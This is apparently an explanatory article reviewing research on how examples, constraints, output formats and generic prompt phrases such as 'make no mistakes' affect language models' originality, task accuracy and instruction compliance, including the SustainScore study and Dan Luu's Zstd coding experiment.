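*Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (2025) measured a similar effect in language models that had to write a sentence containing certain words in a given order. The researchers added one example, "My favorite words are apple, place, tree, and pick", whose pattern works for any set of words. Every model's sentences became more alike, although the models often departed from the pattern. Most models also included more of the required words, but only two Llama models got better at putting them in the required order, and the others got considerably worse.

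Giving an example does not necessarily make ideas less original. In the plastic bottle experiment, average originality barely changed when the example was using the bottle to store and dispense yarn. The ideas may still have shifted towards similar storage uses, since average originality does not measure how closely they resembled the example.

The pull can even be useful when the examples are good. Padmakumar and colleagues gave five examples of poetry writing to a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. When they replaced randomly chosen examples with highly novel ones, the share of unseen six-word sequences rose from 57% to 61%, and quality also rose slightly. Story endings hardly changed. This shows that better examples can help, but not that having examples is better than having none, so it is compatible with Anthropic's experience that removing examples helped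 Claude Code.

### The best output and who picks it

A company that wants a broad range of products needs many varied ideas, while a writer who wants one good opening line needs only the best idea.

Changing a prompt sometimes increases originality more than running the same prompt many times and picking the best response. In the data from Haase and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses to the plain request had an average originality of 3.50, with a standard deviation of 0.06. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 responses would score about 3.65. With the creative persona, the average response scored 4.26. But each score is an average over a whole list, and individual ideas vary much more than lists do, so the single best idea may depend less on the prompt.

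The same caution applies to the most original 1% of responses. Grok 4.1 produced 66 of them, more than any other model, although it ranked only third on average originality. The creative persona raised Grok's average score to 4.39, above the 4.36 cutoff for the top 1%.

An instruction can also improve the average output but weaken the best ones. In the poetry test by Padmakumar and colleagues, banning already-used concepts raised the average novelty score, which combines originality and quality, by 0.008, but lowered it by 0.040 among the top tenth of outputs. Both changes are small, but a poet looking for one good line would care more about the drop among the top outputs.

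Choosing the best creative output requires a judge, whereas a programmer using pass@k can often run a test. Morain and Ventura had GPT-4o pick the best of ten candidates for each piece in their survey, then collected 189 responses from people. When people ranked the pieces from 4 (first) to 1 (last), those from basic prompts averaged 2.74 and those from optimised prompts 2.15. When people rated the pieces separately, the averages were almost equal, at 3.28 and 3.27 out of 5. The optimiser had used GPT-4o's scores to improve its prompts, so it may have raised those scores without producing pieces that people liked more.

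Machine scores agree only moderately with human judgements. Padmakumar and colleagues found correlations between 0.53 and 0.62 for quality. A correlation of 0.6 means that machine scores account for about a third of the variation in human ratings. Giving the machine examples of human scoring may not improve agreement. *CLIN* (2026), a study of short Persian literary texts, found that such examples generally reduced agreement with human ratings of creativity.

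Measures of diversity that use embeddings can be misleading, because embeddings reflect wording as well as meaning. Deng and colleagues give the example of a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, which score 0.71 for similarity because both descriptions mention sensors and an app. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit score only 0.37. The researchers therefore sorted ideas into categories instead.

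These errors can favour longer instructions. In Morain and Ventura's survey, GPT-4o overrated pieces from basic prompts by 0.19 points out of 5, those from handwritten prompts by 0.53 and those from optimised prompts by 0.76. Haase and colleagues found that longer ideas tended to get higher originality scores, with a correlation of 0.35. Adjusting for length left Gemini 3 Pro in first place but moved a Qwen model from sixth to third. The 0.4-point gain from the creative persona could therefore be smaller if human readers did the scoring.

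## How constraints interfere with solving a task

A constraint may change a story about a dragon without making it worse. But mathematics problems and programming tasks have right answers, so researchers can measure how much an instruction reduces success. The cleanest test uses self-evident constraints, because selection cannot explain a drop in success under them.

### Constraints that the answer already met

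Qi, Peng and colleagues ran this test on 21 models in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. They used 1,000 mathematics problems, 1,200 multi-hop questions (which require combining several facts) and about 300 programming tasks. For each model, the experiment had four steps:

1. Give the model every task without constraints, and keep only the tasks it solves.
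2. Extract five constraints from each successful answer, one each for its length, keywords, method, style and structure.
3. Add the five constraints to the task in random order.
4. Run the model on the new prompt and check whether it still solves the task.

Scripts worked out the length and keyword constraints from each answer, and a language model described the answer's method, style and structure. For example, an answer with 20 sentences might lead to an instruction to write at least 18. The researchers checked 200 constraints by hand, and 195 matched the answers they came from.

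Qi and colleagues call the resulting measure SustainScore:

SustainScore = tasks solved both without and with the constraints ÷ tasks solved without them

A model scores 100% if adding constraints does not reduce its performance on the task. The score depends only on solving the task, so a model is not penalized for ignoring the constraints.

| Model | Mathematics | Multi-hop questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
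| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average of all 21 models. GPT-4.1 mini failed almost half of the programming tasks it had just solved, even though it follows 90.9% of the instructions in IFEval, a standard test of how well models follow simple constraints.

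One problem Claude got wrong was a school math question about three people who own crabs. The added constraints included a ban on the word "metal" and a minimum of 18 sentences. Claude correctly worked out that the three owned 40, 36 and 46 crabs and wrote out the addition, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

### How much of the loss comes from the constraints

Keeping only solved tasks can lower SustainScore even when constraints do no harm, because some of those successes were lucky. Suppose a model always solves 60 of 100 problems and solves each of the other 40 half the time. It will solve about 80 on the first run. On a second run with no constraints added, it will solve the same 60 again but only about 10 of the 20 it was lucky with, so its SustainScore will be about 87.5%. Its overall accuracy will not have changed, because it will also solve about 10 of the problems it failed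 the first time, but SustainScore doesn't count those.

Qi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token, so repeating a prompt should give nearly the same answer. But any added text shifts the probabilities, and the model may then fail a problem it barely solved before, whatever the text asks for.

The paper includes a control, run on six open models, that helps to estimate this effect. The researchers paraphrased each mathematics problem to make it as long as the constrained prompt, without adding any constraint.

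| Model | Longer paraphrase | Five constraints | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7% | 86.5% | 6.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6% | 87.2% | 5.4 points |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7% | 91.1% | 4.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2% | 90.3% | 2.9 points |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9% | 89.9% | 8.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5% | 91.3% | 4.2 points |

The constraints themselves therefore lowered mathematics scores by about 3 to 8 points. Qi and colleagues describe the drop under the paraphrase as negligible, but for five of the six models it accounts for roughly half or more of the total loss. The remaining difference still supports interference, because the paraphrased prompts were just as long and were also reworded.

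Nobody ran the control on multi-hop questions or code, where the losses were larger. Lucky successes may also be more common on multi-hop questions. Without constraints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered only 45.1% of them correctly, compared with 84.8% of the mathematics problems, so it may have barely managed more of the ones it got right. Its 85.0% could include several points of ordinary variation.

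The number of constraints mattered surprisingly little on mathematics. The 15 smaller models averaged 87.0% with all five constraints and between 87.5% and 90.4% with only one, depending on its type. These results fit a fixed drop from changing the prompt at all better than a separate drop from each constraint, which should have made five constraints much worse than one. On code, the same models averaged 63.9% with five constraints and between 70.0% and 87.4% with one, so the effects of the constraints do seem to add up there.

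Qi and colleagues also tested eight models on the mathematics problems while raising the number of required keywords from 1 to 16. Task success fell over the first five keywords and then levelled off, averaging 84%. The models met more than 94% of the keyword constraints, so an evaluation that checked only for the keywords would have missed the drop in task success.

Moving the constraints to the start of the prompt did not remove the loss, and neither did telling the model to put the correct solution first. Telling GLM-Z1-32B to think before writing an answer that met the constraints lowered its score further, from 89.9% to 77.9%.

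### Wrong answers and wrong formats

Qi and colleagues read 50 failed answers and found two main types of failure. In some, the model reasoned incorrectly. In others, it found the right solution but broke an output requirement, such as a requirement to give units, or left out a boundary case.

One programming task was to write a function named `are_intervals_intersecting`. A constraint then required the word "close" in a function or variable name. Gemini 2.5 Flash could have put the word in a variable name, but it renamed the function `are_close_intervals_intersecting`. The logic was correct, but any test or other code that called the function by its original name would fail. This is a real problem for a programmer, but it doesn't show whether the model reasoned worse.

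Failures like this may explain much of GPT-4.1 mini's 50.8% on code. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) gave the same model the 164 problems that make up about half of Qi and colleagues' programming set, and checked its programs with more thorough tests. The prompts covered all 27 combinations of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. GPT-4.1 mini solved 87.2% of the problems with a plain prompt and between 83.5% and 90.2% with each combination. None of these instructions dictated the program's length or the names in it, so the model seems sensitive to particular constraints rather than to added instructions in general.

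The baseline figures for code also look odd. Five of the six largest models in Qi and colleagues' study, each from a different company, have the same accuracy without constraints, 77.1%. Either the test set has a ceiling or the table has an error.

Jadhav and colleagues report harm from combining instructions, but only compared with an optimistic prediction that the instructions' separate effects would add up. GPT-4o mini solved 73.8% of the problems with no added instructions. It solved 73.2%, one problem fewer, when asked for JSON (a text format that other programs can read), given an expert persona and told the task was important. This combined score was 12.2 points below the prediction. Each instruction had helped or made little difference when used alone, but the gains disappeared when all three were used together.

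### Attention to the constraints

To look for a mechanism, Qi and colleagues measured the models' attention. A language model contains many attention heads, which determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. At every step, the researchers found the smallest set of tokens that together received half of a head's attention. They compared the share of constraint tokens in that set with the share in the whole text. A score of 2 would mean that constraint tokens were twice as common in the set as in the text overall.

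In seven models working on mathematics problems, attention to the constraints was higher in failed answers than in successful ones, and the gap widened towards the end of the answer. Qi and colleagues suggest that too much attention to the constraints interferes with the reasoning.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation. Difficult problems might cause both wrong answers and more attention to the constraints. An answer that has already gone wrong might also end with more text written mainly to meet a required length or style. A stronger test would reduce a model's attention to the constraints, change nothing else, and check whether the model solves more problems.

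### Asking for a fixed format

Experiments on output formats provide better evidence of interference, partly because they are better controlled. Any correct answer to a math problem can be written in JSON, so asking for JSON doesn't rule out any solution.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) had ten models answer mathematics, science and logic questions, either in free text or in one of four formats. For the six open-weight models, they made 144 comparisons between a format and free text. The change was statistically significant in 76 of these comparisons, and in 72 of the 76 the model did worse with the format.

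Asking a model for a specific format caused most of the loss in accuracy, which researchers had often blamed on software that enforces the format by blocking tokens. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick found a significant effect in 39 cases, and in 36 of them the effect was already present when the prompt merely asked for the format. Models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they answered freely first and then reformatted the answer, so they could evidently still solve the problems.

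Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did little or no worse when the prompt asked for a format, and often did better on logic puzzles. The template's reasoning field seems to have made them work through the puzzles more carefully.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, separated the effect of a format from the effect of a longer prompt by comparing three prompts on 100 hard competition problems. One was a short request to think step by step. The other two asked the model to restate the problem, list the known values, choose an approach and verify each step, but one allowed ordinary prose and the other required a long JSON template.

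| Model | Short request | Detailed request, prose | Detailed request, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's accuracy collapsed mostly because it ran out of tokens. The experiment allowed 2,048 tokens per answer, and Haiku hit that limit on 49% of its JSON answers. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its accuracy rose to 84.0%. GPT-4o mini never hit the limit, and raising it barely helped (34% against 36%), so its loss seems to come from interference between solving the problem and filling in the template.

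The size of the template also explains why Haiku lost 36 points in this experiment but none in *The Format Tax*, which used simple templates. When Fan gave Haiku a short JSON template with one field for reasoning, it scored 90.3%, slightly better than with free text.

Sonnet's immunity is less certain than it appears in the table. In a separate set of runs, it scored 93% with the long template, but only 60% and 63% when Fan repeated that condition later. Fan attributes the drop to changes in Anthropic's service, since Sonnet's other scores stayed the same. That may be right, but a developer using the service would still get the lower accuracy.

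Stronger models may also lose accuracy on harder problems. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, when it answered freely and 91.0% when it answered in JSON. This difference of seven problems could be due to chance. When Opus could reason at length before answering, its accuracy with JSON rose to 94.7%.

Fan concludes that a format does harm when it takes up capacity the model needs to solve the problem. The results fit that idea reasonably well, although "capacity" covers both a limit on tokens and something internal that nobody measured directly. In either case, the practical remedy is to let the model work out the answer before it fills in the template.

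### Following many instructions at once

A typical context file contains many more than five constraints. Even if no instruction makes the task harder, an agent becomes less likely to follow all of them as the list grows. If it follows each instruction with probability p, and its lapses are independent, it follows all k with probability p^k. At 95% each, it follows all of ten instructions 60% of the time (0.95^10) and all of twenty 36% of the time. At 99% each, it follows all ten 90% of the time.

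How often the agent follows all ten instructions depends on whether its lapses are independent. If they all happened in the same runs, it would follow all ten 95% of the time. Real models lie somewhere between complete independence and complete overlap.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, August 2026) measured how quickly this happens. Its benchmark tests 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types. A typical prompt asks for a short essay on renewable energy with exactly three paragraphs, no letter "e", no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Programs check every constraint, so no language model has to judge the responses.

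For each model, Vasileva found the smallest number of constraints at which fewer than half of the responses met all of them. This threshold was seven for GPT-5.5, six for Claude Opus 4.7, four for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and three or fewer for the other 12 models.

With eight constraints, the models met each one 41% of the time on average, but met all eight in only 5.7% of responses. Raising 41% to the eighth power would give less than 0.1%. Success rates differed widely between models and between constraints, and the best models on the easiest combinations probably account for most of the responses that met all eight. Multiplying success rates works for one agent whose rates are known, but it can be badly wrong when applied to an average.

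Compounding also explains only part of the decline. The chance of meeting an individual constraint fell from 72% when it stood alone to 41% when there were eight. Compounding alone would leave that rate unchanged, so additional constraints must have made each one harder to meet. Vasileva found little sign that particular pairs clash. Failures were almost uncorrelated, except where two constraints depended on the same feature. For example, writing the wrong number of sentences broke several rules at once.

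Compliance with constraints on structure, such as an exact number of paragraphs or sentences, fell about twice as fast as compliance with constraints on words. Models produced the right number of paragraphs almost every time when that was the only constraint, but only 40% of the time across all the combinations of constraints. For required words, the corresponding figures were 98% and 80%. A model only has to include a required word once, but it has to keep count of sentences until the end. Many of the failures were near misses, such as 48 words instead of 50.

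The thresholds depend partly on how much the models were allowed to write. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 tokens to 16,384. DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold rose from three constraints to five with a larger limit. Asking models to plan before writing had no consistent effect. Letting them check and revise their answers, or try five times, raised the threshold by at most two constraints. Five attempts helped less than they would have if each attempt were independent, because a model tended to repeat its mistakes.

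### Compliance is not task success

Vasileva's benchmark measures compliance with the constraints, not the accuracy or quality of the essays on renewable energy, and the paper leaves the effect on the underlying task to future work. An agent that writes 48 words instead of 50 has broken an instruction but hasn't necessarily solved the problem any worse. The collapse in compliance is therefore not a loss of capability, unless the constraints are part of what makes the result correct.

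It also doesn't contradict the 94% compliance that Qi and colleagues found with up to 16 keywords. Required words are among the easiest constraints in Vasileva's benchmark, and Qi's keywords came from answers the same model had already written, so it was likely to use them anyway. If the 94% counts keywords one at a time, the model may still have often missed at least one. A model that included each of 16 keywords 94% of the time would include all of them in only 37% of its answers, assuming the misses were independent.

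Everyday requirements are also easier to meet than exact counts. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in conversations where the user added requirements along the way. One set of tasks used constraints on form that a program can check, such as placing a keyword at an exact position. The other used requirements such as keeping a persona or staying within a topic, which language models judged. The models met 37.5% of the individual constraints on form and 90.6% of the everyday requirements. But the everyday tasks had an average of 6.8 requirements each, and models met all of them in 53.0% to 76.5% of tasks, depending on the model.

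With constraints on form, the share of complete successes fell from 33.4% for one constraint to 20.5% for two and 12.5% for three. The chance of meeting each individual constraint hardly changed, so at these small numbers the decline came from the compounding chance of missing at least one. In conversations of four to ten user turns, the models were also no more likely to break a constraint from the start of the conversation than one from the latest message, so forgetting earlier instructions does not explain the failures.

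When instructions conflict, adding another can sometimes help. In *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers to a prompt and estimated whether meeting one constraint made meeting another less likely. When it did, they had a model write an extra instruction to reconcile the two. For example, if a prompt asks for a comprehensive text of under 200 words, the extra instruction might be to use short sections with bullet points for key details. This cut violations by 39% compared with a standard prompt, and accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks did not fall. The tests used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the results are evidence against the idea that every added instruction makes a model worse.

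Leaving constraints out can also hurt performance when the agent would not have guessed them. In *FDE-Gym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents deliver working systems and can question the people who need them, three leading models scored between 0.73 and 0.82 when the task stated its constraints. When the agents had to discover the constraints, their scores fell by 0.28 on average. Part of the drop was a penalty for asking more questions, but the finished systems were also worse. Unlike the self-evident constraints that Qi and colleagues added, these gave the agents new information, which evidently helped much more than the extra reading hurt.

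### Reasoning before the answer

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to help them handle constraints that require planning. Xu and colleagues tested the same models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning, the share of tasks on which Qwen3.5-27B met every constraint on form rose from 22.3% to 37.6%, and the share for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B rose from 16.0% to 28.0%. By comparison, increasing model size from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters added only about 7 points. Reasoning also lengthened responses from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100.

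*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports a different overall result with the older Qwen3 models. On IFEval, reasoning lowered the share of prompts on which a model met every constraint by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. Although the net drop was small, 10–20% of prompts switched between success and failure.

Reasoning raised compliance by 5.3 points for constraints that require counting or coordinating parts of the answer, but lowered it by 8.5 points for constraints on exact form, where a single stray punctuation mark counts as a failure. Some of that drop came from changes in length, because longer answers have more places for errors. Among answers of similar length, the drop was only about 2 points.

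Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, which makes a neat pattern easier to find. But the same division then held in all four models from another family, Tencent's Hunyuan. The division may also explain the larger gains in *ComplexIF*, where many constraints involve positions and counts that a model can work out in advance.

Reasoning also helps preserve performance on the task itself. In *The Format Tax*, it removed most of the loss that format requests caused in mathematics, science and logic, because the models could solve the problem before formatting the answer. But when the models did writing tasks in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, reasoning failed to close the gap in quality and sometimes widened it. This is probably because a model can work out a mathematical answer in advance but still has to compose prose while it produces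 the markup.

### Training against interference

Qi and colleagues compared versions of the same base model that had received different training. Llama-3.1-8B had a SustainScore of 87.2% on mathematics after ordinary instruction training, 75.2% after training on long worked examples of reasoning, and 88.0% after reinforcement learning on mathematics. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the scores were 92.8%, 92.2% and 95.8%, in the same order. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reinforcement learning makes models more robust to constraints.

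The Qwen model with reinforcement learning may have kept solving the problems partly because it followed the constraints less closely, which SustainScore does not penalise. It followed only 52.8% of the instructions in IFEval, compared with 87.4% for the ordinary version. Different organisations also trained these models on different data, so it is hard to attribute the result to the training method alone.

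Other training methods aim to improve obedience without this tradeoff:

- *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (2026) uses reinforcement learning that gives more weight to instructions a model rarely manages to follow. It improved two small Qwen models by up to 9.2 points on IFBench, a harder successor to IFEval.
- *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) finds the first place where a model's written reasoning breaks an instruction and trains the model on a correction at that point. Compliance improved, and the model largely kept its skills on other tasks.
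- *RAIN-Merging* (2026) combines the parameters of existing models instead of retraining one, in a way that preserves how the reasoning model sets out its thoughts.

Results like these show that a model can be trained to comply better without losing its other skills. They do not settle whether the trained models lose less when a prompt adds self-evident constraints, which would require running the same problems with and without those constraints. OpenAI designed the GPT-4.1 family to follow instructions more closely, and Jadhav and colleagues found that it handled combined instructions much more steadily than GPT-4o did. That design may explain the difference, but the two families also differ in other ways.

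### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a SustainScore for models from the second half of 2026. The original study's best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. *ComplexIF* came out in November 2026, but it measures compliance instead, and the models it tests date from the first half of that year or earlier.

The older numbers may overstate the problem, since the threshold has risen with successive models. In Vasileva's benchmark, it rose from two constraints for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to three for Claude Opus 4.6 and six for Claude Opus 4.7. For OpenAI's models, it rose from two for GPT-5.2 to three for GPT-5.4 Pro and seven for GPT-5.5. A similar improvement in task success under constraints would be unsurprising, but a higher threshold doesn't guarantee it, since GPT-4.1 mini complied well but had one of the worst losses on code. A useful rerun of Qi and colleagues'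 experiment would add the paraphrase control to the programming tasks and score renamed functions separately from wrong algorithms.

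## "Make no mistakes" and other generic instructions

Unlike a required format, which gives a model extra work, "make no mistakes" adds no requirement beyond the correct answer the user already wanted. In the probability model, the outputs that satisfy the phrase are exactly the correct ones, so a model that followed it perfectly would always succeed. A real model can't discard its wrong answers because it can't identify them. The phrase rules out no correct answers, so it could lower a model's success rate only through interference.

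### Why the phrase might work, and why it might not

Telling an agent to "make no mistakes" might lead it to work longer or run another test before stopping. By Reynolds and McDonell's reasoning, it might also produce more careful text, since careful work is perhaps a more likely continuation of that instruction than sloppy work.

The blog post *Make No Mistakes*, by 4gravitons, makes a similar argument in terms of stories. A chatbot writes one half of a dialogue with a fictional AI assistant, so telling it to "make no mistakes" pushes it towards stories in which an AI has been given that instruction. Its written reasoning might then include occasional checks for what could have gone wrong, which would catch some real errors. But stories about infallible computers sometimes end badly. The post quotes HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, boasting that no computer of its series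 has ever made a mistake.

The post also gives a reason to doubt that checking would help much. While studying for a Danish exam, its author noticed that students who miss a wrong preposition on the first reading often miss it on the next. With too many checks, they start changing right answers to wrong ones. Similarly, an agent that has misread a specification may make the same mistake when it reviews its work.

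The main reason to expect "make no mistakes" to have no effect is that it gives the model no information about where mistakes are likely or what would count as one. Developers also train models by rewarding correct answers, so a model should already favour them without the instruction. A user who wants more effort can often get it through a setting that controls how long the model works.

By 2026 "make no mistakes" had become a joke about "vibe coders", people who leave the programming to an AI, as if the AI made errors only because nobody had told it not to. In May of that year the investor Marc Andreessen posted a custom prompt that called the model a world-class expert in all domains and told it never to hallucinate. Tangermann's *Marc Andreessen Mocked for Accidentally Revealing That He Seems to Have a Deep Misunderstanding* collected some of the ridicule that followed. Other people use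 such lines in earnest. According to *Why your LLM makes mistakes even when you tell it not to*, the phrase appears in system prompts and rules files, sometimes after a line telling the model that it is a meticulous senior engineer. That post says the phrase does nothing, which is a reasonable guess but needs a test.

### Luu's test of 30 prompts

The programmer Dan Luu ran one in September 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, had to implement the data compression format Zstd in the programming language Rust. Luu had already used the task to compare programming languages, giving agents the format's published specification but no internet access.

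Luu tested 26 prompt conditions. The default prompt gave no instructions about testing, and each of the others added a short instruction, such as "Use test-driven development" or "Make no mistakes". In four other conditions, the agent had a skill, which is a file of instructions that it can open when it judges the file relevant. Luu ran each of the 30 conditions 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at extra-high effort, 4,800 runs in all, and counted the runs that passed every hidden test.

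Before looking at the results, Luu predicted with 95% confidence that "Make no mistakes" would not beat the default, because so many people had tried it as a joke that somebody would have noticed if it worked. Luu was much less sure about the other predictions. For example, Luu gave a 55% chance that test-driven development (writing each test before the code that has to pass it) would do badly, and a 52% chance that formal methods (tools for proving things about programs) would not do especially well.

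"Make no mistakes" scored slightly higher than the default. Luu still counts the prediction as correct, because the two scores were close and the runs looked like random draws from the default at every level of detail. The table shows each condition's rank, with 1 as the best.

| Kind of instruction | Conditions and their ranks |
|---|---|
| No technique | "Make no mistakes" (6), default (9) |
| Reviewing the code | Audit and fuzz risky areas (7), audit (8) |
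| Generated or comparative tests | Property-based testing (2), Proptest (3), metamorphic testing (11), fuzzing (15), Hegel (22), QuickCheck (25), differential testing (28) |
| Formal methods | ACL2 (4), Kani (5), TLA+ (12), SMT solvers (13), Creusot (18), Spin (23), Lean 4 (26), Alloy (29), Verus (30) |
| Other testing | Insta (14), agent's own choice of technique (16), mutation testing (17), Rust's built-in tests (19), rstest (20), test-driven development (24) |
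| Skills | Luu's own (1), ECC (10), Trail of Bits (21), Hegel (27) |

Only eight of the 29 alternatives scored above the default. Luu's explanation is that agents used the techniques superficially, so most of the instructions just gave them useless work. Verus, for example, can prove that code matches its specification. Agents instead used it to prove abstract facts about arithmetic, and some of their proofs only restated an assumption. They relied on ordinary tests to get the code right, and those tests were often poor. Zstd sometimes splits data into four streams, and agents with Verus tested this feature in 89 of 160 runs, exactly as often as agents with no instructions. But the agents with Verus were more likely to make all four streams identical, so those tests could not show whether the program had mixed them up.

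Fuzzing, which means feeding a program random inputs, had a different problem. Most agents sent random bytes, which a Zstd program rejects almost immediately, so the tests never reached the difficult code. In 10 of the 160 runs, agents generated random inputs with a valid structure, and they found real bugs in half of those runs.

Agents told to use test-driven development wrote twice as many tests, and in 67 of 160 runs they had a failing test before they had written much code, which never happened under the default. But their tests tended to miss the hard cases, and they were more likely to fail the hidden test of the four streams. Luu doesn't know why, but the programmer Yossi Kreinin suggests that someone who writes the tests first knows less about which parts of the code will be hard.

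The skills from outside sources did no better than the default. The one for Hegel, a testing library, is more than 20,000 tokens long, including its reference text. Compared with simply telling agents to use Hegel, it raised costs by 26% at medium effort and 41% at extra-high effort, and didn't make the programs more correct. The ECC skill, a popular guide to testing in Rust, scored almost as well as the default, but largely because of agents that ignored it. The seven agents that never opened the file all passed every test, as did nine that opened it late. Agents that read it earlier did worse. These groups are small, and agents may have skipped the file for reasons related to how the run was going.

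A short skill that Luu wrote in a couple of minutes scored highest. Its instructions were to list the areas likely to hide subtle bugs before starting, and to devise a check for each that would give a different result under a plausible misreading. Agents were also supposed to work out the risky results again in a fresh context, without seeing the code, and to prefer random inputs that would reach interesting parts of the program. They almost never did the fresh-context step. They were good at naming risky areas but didn't always test them well. One agent correctly noted that Zstd reads certain bits in reverse order and wrote a test for it, but still got the order wrong. The test missed the error because its input was a palindrome.

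These results are some evidence against the strong version of the claim, because "Make no mistakes" did no visible harm. The instructions that seemed harmful were the ones that changed what the agents spent their time on.

### How small an effect the test could miss

Suppose that about half the runs pass. With 160 runs in each of two conditions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their pass rates is

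1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 160 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 160) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percentage points either way. Since "Make no mistakes" scored close to the default, an effect much larger than that is unlikely in this setting. A gain or loss of five points would fit the data comfortably. At a single effort level, with 80 runs in each condition, the margin widens to about 15 points. If 90% of runs pass, it shrinks to about 7 points for the full 160.

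Detecting a five-point effect four times out of five would take nearly 1,600 runs per condition, about ten times as many as Luu made. Luu's comparison of programming languages gives a figure of around $20 per implementation, and at that rate the test would cost more than $60,000. Detecting a two-point effect would take almost 10,000 runs per condition, but an effect that small might still be worth having for a company that runs millions of agents, since adding the phrase is free.

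The ranks are even less reliable. If all 30 conditions had the same true pass rate of 50%, chance alone would put the best at about 58% and the worst at about 42%. Luu's skill ranking first is therefore weak evidence that it works, and Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from the order.

The agents' behavior is better evidence than their scores. If "Make no mistakes" worked by raising effort or prompting more checks, it should have changed the number of tests or the amount of rework. Luu found no such change, though the results for test-driven development show that one would be easy to see in 160 runs. An undetected benefit is therefore less likely than the margin of error alone would suggest, at least for this model.

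Luu tested one model on one main task, with a brief look at others, including one based on the specification of IMAP, an email protocol. Zstd has an unusually complete specification, so we can infer little from the result about vague requests, where an instruction to be careful might lead an agent to question its assumptions. The write-up also leaves out many experimental details. Luu does say that a couple of striking early results came from set-up errors and disappeared once those were fixed. Luu also says that the count excludes runs in which ACL2 ran out of memory, which could make its fourth place look better than it should.

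An earlier post by Luu, *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, shows how a useless phrase could gain a good reputation from too few test runs. It tested "caveman mode", a popular prompt that makes an agent write as tersely as possible to save tokens. After two runs of a code-optimization task, GPT-5.5 had cost an average of $12.45 with the prompt and $40.38 without it. Most of that gap came from a single run without the prompt that cost about $58. After 50 runs, the averages were $17.97 and $24.21. On two further tasks the prompt seemed to make the results slightly worse, and across more models and effort levels the differences were too small and inconsistent for Luu to bother using it.

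### Politeness, tips and personas

Tone is easier to test on exam questions than on programs, because each run costs little. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School study, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the 198 multiple-choice questions of GPQA Diamond, a doctorate-level science test. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question". The researchers ran every question 100 times with each prompt on each model, which made 19,800 runs per prompt and model.

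They then counted how many questions each model got right in all 100 runs, in at least 90, and in at least 51. The table shows how many percentage points better or worse the models did when ordered than when asked politely.

| Model | Right every time | Right in at least 90 runs | Right in at least 51 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | +3.5 | +4.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | +1.5 | +0.5 | −6.6 |

Only the 6.6-point difference was statistically significant, and GPT-4o's difference on the same measure was in the opposite direction. These results provide no evidence that politeness consistently helps or hurts.

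On single questions, though, the wording mattered a great deal. GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with one wording on one question, and 63 points more often with the other wording on another. If the wording made no difference, the largest gap among 198 questions would be around 20 points, so the biggest effects are real. They cancel out on average because neither "please" nor "I order you" suits more questions than the other. The models ran at temperature 0, so when two answers are almost equally probable, changing a few words can switch nearly all the runs from one answer to the other.

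This explains how two honest people can disagree about whether a phrase helps. A programmer who tries "please" on one difficult problem may see a large, repeatable improvement that won't carry over to the next problem. A phrase with no average effect can also still change the results on individual tasks, so someone who has tuned a prompt to a fixed set of tasks may find that deleting a meaningless line breaks some of them and fixes others.

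The instruction on how to format the answer did have a consistent effect in the Wharton prompts. Removing it cut the share of questions that GPT-4o got right every time by 8.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o mini's share by 12.1. The share they got right in a majority of runs hardly changed. The instruction seems to have made the models more consistent on questions they could already usually answer, which is close to what the weak version of the claim predicts. Both models date from 2024 and neither reasons at length before answering, so current models may be less sensitive to the instruction.

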